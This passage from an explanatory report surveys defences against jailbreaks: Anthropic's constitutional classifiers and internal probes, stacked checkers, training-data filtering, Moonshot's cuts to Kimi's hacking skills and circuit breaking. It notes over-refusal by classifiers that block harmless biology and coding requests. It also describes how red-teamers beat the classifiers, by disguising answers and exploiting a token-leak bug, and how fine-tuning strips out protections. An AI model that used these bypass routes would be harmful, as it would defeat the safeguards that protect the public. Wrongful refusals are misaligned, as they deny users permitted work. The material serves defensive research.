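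The new model was slightly worse than Pythia on most other tests. It answered 35.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Pythia's 38.6%, and solved 14.0% of a set of programming problems, compared with 15.2%. The researchers attribute this to repeating their training data nearly ten times. Qwen scored 57.0% and 68.9%, but it had trained on more than 20 times as much text, so the gap is poor evidence of how much the channel lowers performance. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much computing power as the pre-training.

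Developers can add steering to a finished model with far fewer resources. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* by changing the model's internal activity at only a few prompt tokens. They report a better balance between usefulness and resistance to attack than when they changed the activity throughout the text. Castillo and colleagues found that their channel was no more resistant than such later additions to attackers who could directly alter the model's internal activity. Their model also predicts its own labels from the text when nobody sets the channel, and a crafted input might influence those predictions.

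Their tests measured whether a concept stayed in the answers, not whether the model refused dangerous requests. If an instruction to refuse such requests came through a separate channel, it could stay in force whatever the user wrote, but the model would still have to recognise a dangerous request in disguise.

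## Independent checks and removed knowledge

Developers can limit the harm a manipulated model does without controlling which text can steer it. A separate program can check each conversation and stop harmful answers, or developers can keep the model from learning dangerous material.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the chemistry rules allow explanations of household chemicals but not help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they block. The researchers then have these translated, reworded and recast in the style of known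 jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. They fine-tune a language model on the results to tell allowed content from blocked content, adding ordinary harmless requests so that it learns what not to block.

One classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, and also learns to block attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. The other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. This protection also depends on the software around the classifiers. In one test, a bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer, and one tester seemed at first to have found a universal jailbreak.

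In tests summarized in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. Refusals of users' ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was too few to rule out chance. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

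People who could adapt their attacks did better than the results with prepared prompts suggest. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. None of the 339 participants got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but then four did, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the test.

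### Reading the answer together with the question

Some attackers got the model to word its answers so that they looked harmless unless read with the question. The output classifier checked only the answers, so it missed these attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation.

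An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one, so the rate fell by about half. With so few successes, this is weak evidence that the new design is better. If the designs were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the new one's favour about a quarter of the time.

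Disguising a request also makes the model's help worse. Two of the attacks that beat the old classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the model's performance less.

Reading both sides of every conversation increased the computation needed for checking by half. The researchers therefore screened conversations first with a classifier that needed less computation and passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. They later replaced that first classifier with something that needed even less.

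### A checker inside the model

Ball and colleagues proved that a filter much weaker than the model can miss a request that the model can decode. But a checker does not have to repeat the decoding if it can use the model's own results. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity.

At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the products to get a score. This takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion weights, while running a separate checker with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token.

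Training the probe was harder than running it, because each training label covers a whole conversation and a harmful conversation may start harmlessly. If two conversations share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 50%. The researchers gave the highest-scoring tokens most of the weight in training, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

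Of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts from earlier tests, about 1.4% succeeded against the probe, slightly more than against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

The probe only partly answers Ball's objection. It is a weighted sum, so it can detect only patterns that the model represents fairly simply, and a model can decode a request without representing it as harmful. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. That may be true of Claude, but Goyal and Daumé found that in a Qwen model, harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produced activity that resembled the activity for harmless requests. A probe trained without such examples could easily miss these requests.

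In the final system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1%. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Participants in the same programme had also failed to find one for the version without the probe, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system may therefore have undiscovered universal jailbreaks too.

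### When a second checker helps

The 2025 classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that got past Claude's own training. Suppose that a developer adds another checker that also misses 5%, and blocks a request if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they still miss 5% together and the extra checker is useless. For a correlation ρ between their errors, the share of attacks that both miss is

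0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

A correlation of 0.1 already raises the share to 0.7%, almost three times the figure for independent errors. At 0.5, it is 2.6%.

Someone who tries unrelated attacks at random needs about 14 attempts for an even chance of getting past one of these checkers, and about 277 if there are two checkers with independent errors. An attacker who learns from failures will need fewer, because they can concentrate on the kinds of attack that both checkers miss.

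The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the checkers. The table's figures hold if the checkers' errors are independent and each checker wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 5% | 0.1% |
| Block if either flags the request | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Block only if both flag it | 9.75% | 0.0001% |

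A system that sends only suspicious conversations to its better classifier has the weakness in the last row, because an attack that gets past the cheap screen never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the screen very sensitive. Its false alarms cost some computation but do not block anyone. For the conversations it passes on, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

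With a threshold of zero, a probe score of 1 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.8, so the system lets the answer continue. Scores of 3 and −1 combine to 1.2, so the system stops it.

Combining a classifier with the probe improved results much more than combining two ordinary classifiers, which helped only modestly. Although all three learned from similar data, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Different information seems to have mattered more than an additional model. But all three still share a constitution, so they would probably all miss a kind of harm that it doesn't cover.

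### Where the wrong refusals fall

In a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when the new system is compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, which refused 0.073%.

Both figures are small, but an average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate of wrong refusals for a few people. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry, and all the wrong refusals fell on those, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system wrongly refused 5% of them.

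Claude Fable 5 is an example of this. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide a way to exploit one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic suspended the model worldwide and brought it back on July 1 with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is less disruptive for the user than a refusal.

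The biology classifiers had a similar problem. Anthropic says that at launch they blocked many almost certainly harmless requests as a safety margin. The company narrowed the margin in August, once the classifiers had become better at telling requests apart. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut biology blocks by about 85%, though work in virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

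Classifiers are therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that resisting manipulation must make a system less general. They do not change the model's weights, so the model can still learn any permitted task from a prompt, and better classifiers have reduced both successful attacks and wrong refusals. The trade-off is harder to avoid when harmless and harmful requests are identical. A programmer securing a website and a criminal attacking it may both ask for the flaw in the same piece of code, and a classifier that has only the text cannot distinguish between them.

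### Models that never read the dangerous parts

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the classifiers, so a model with published weights needs protection built into the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one such protection in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and set aside any document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. In one version, the researchers discarded all of these documents. In another, they used a classifier to put some of the harmless ones back for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

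The researchers tested the models on questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. When the models had to assess each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers found no loss of ability on subjects outside biology.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, while earlier methods had failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 10,000 steps could cheaply run more. They think finding good training text would be the larger obstacle, since the research collection they used and related test materials cost over $200,000 to produce.

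But a model can still use knowledge that was filtered out of its training data if the prompt supplies it. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about it. Filtering had left their ability to learn from a prompt intact, which preserves generality but also leaves a route for misuse. An attacker who has to supply the dangerous text gains less from the model, since they could read the text themselves. A company that hosts its model could also use this ability by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The user's authority would then determine whether the model had the knowledge, not only whether it was allowed to share it.

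Filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model doesn't need particular facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the removed subjects, which worked no better than filtering alone.

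### Skills that a model can rebuild

Removing a skill is harder when a model can assemble it from other abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful for hacking before publishing its weights in November 2026. Moonshot built the model by training Kimi K3 further, and its hacking ability had been growing as that training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security material from the later training data. It also removed security tasks from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but kept the general coding tasks.

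Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5%. The released version therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that the released model is good at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one.

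Moonshot's filtering was a weaker intervention than O'Brien's because it happened only in the later stages, so K3 kept whatever it had already learned about security. Even so, filtering from the start might not have removed much more of K3's hacking skill. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same abilities as fixing one, namely reading code, working out what it does and testing unusual inputs. Removing hacking completely would probably require removing much of the model's programming ability as well. For skills like this, the claim that making a model safer makes it less general looks strong. Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure that loss of generality, because it covers hacking and not ordinary programming.

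### Training on internal activity

Developers can also try to disable knowledge that a model already has. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, trains small additions to the weights in several layers. The training preserves the model's internal activity on harmless text but turns it at right angles to its original direction on dangerous text. If the activity were only two numbers, (3, 4), it might become (−4, 3). These directions are at right angles because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so a later part of the network that relied on the original direction would receive no signal.

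Latent adversarial training, like the adversarial training of image classifiers, uses worst-case examples, but the attack changes the model's internal activity instead of its input. The developer therefore doesn't need to guess which prompt would bring out the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues combined this method with circuit breaking, running four attack steps for each training step.

Circuit breaking had only minor effects on general tests and, unlike filtering, made the models resist answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. This also makes a model less useful to a biologist who wants help with a paper, because it becomes worse at using what it reads about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models as chat assistants, so their tests do not measure how often such a model would refuse harmless requests. They left out a related method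 called TAR because earlier studies had found that fine-tuning could defeat it and that it made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks.

Against attacks through the prompt, circuit breaking did better than filtering when the attacker supplied 16 worked examples, but filtering did better on average against text found by an automated search. Combining the two worked best overall, including against attacks on the model's internal activity. Circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so an attacker with the weights could undo it without dangerous text. No model, with or without filtering, withstood fine-tuning on the dangerous subject followed by a prompt that contained the relevant passage.
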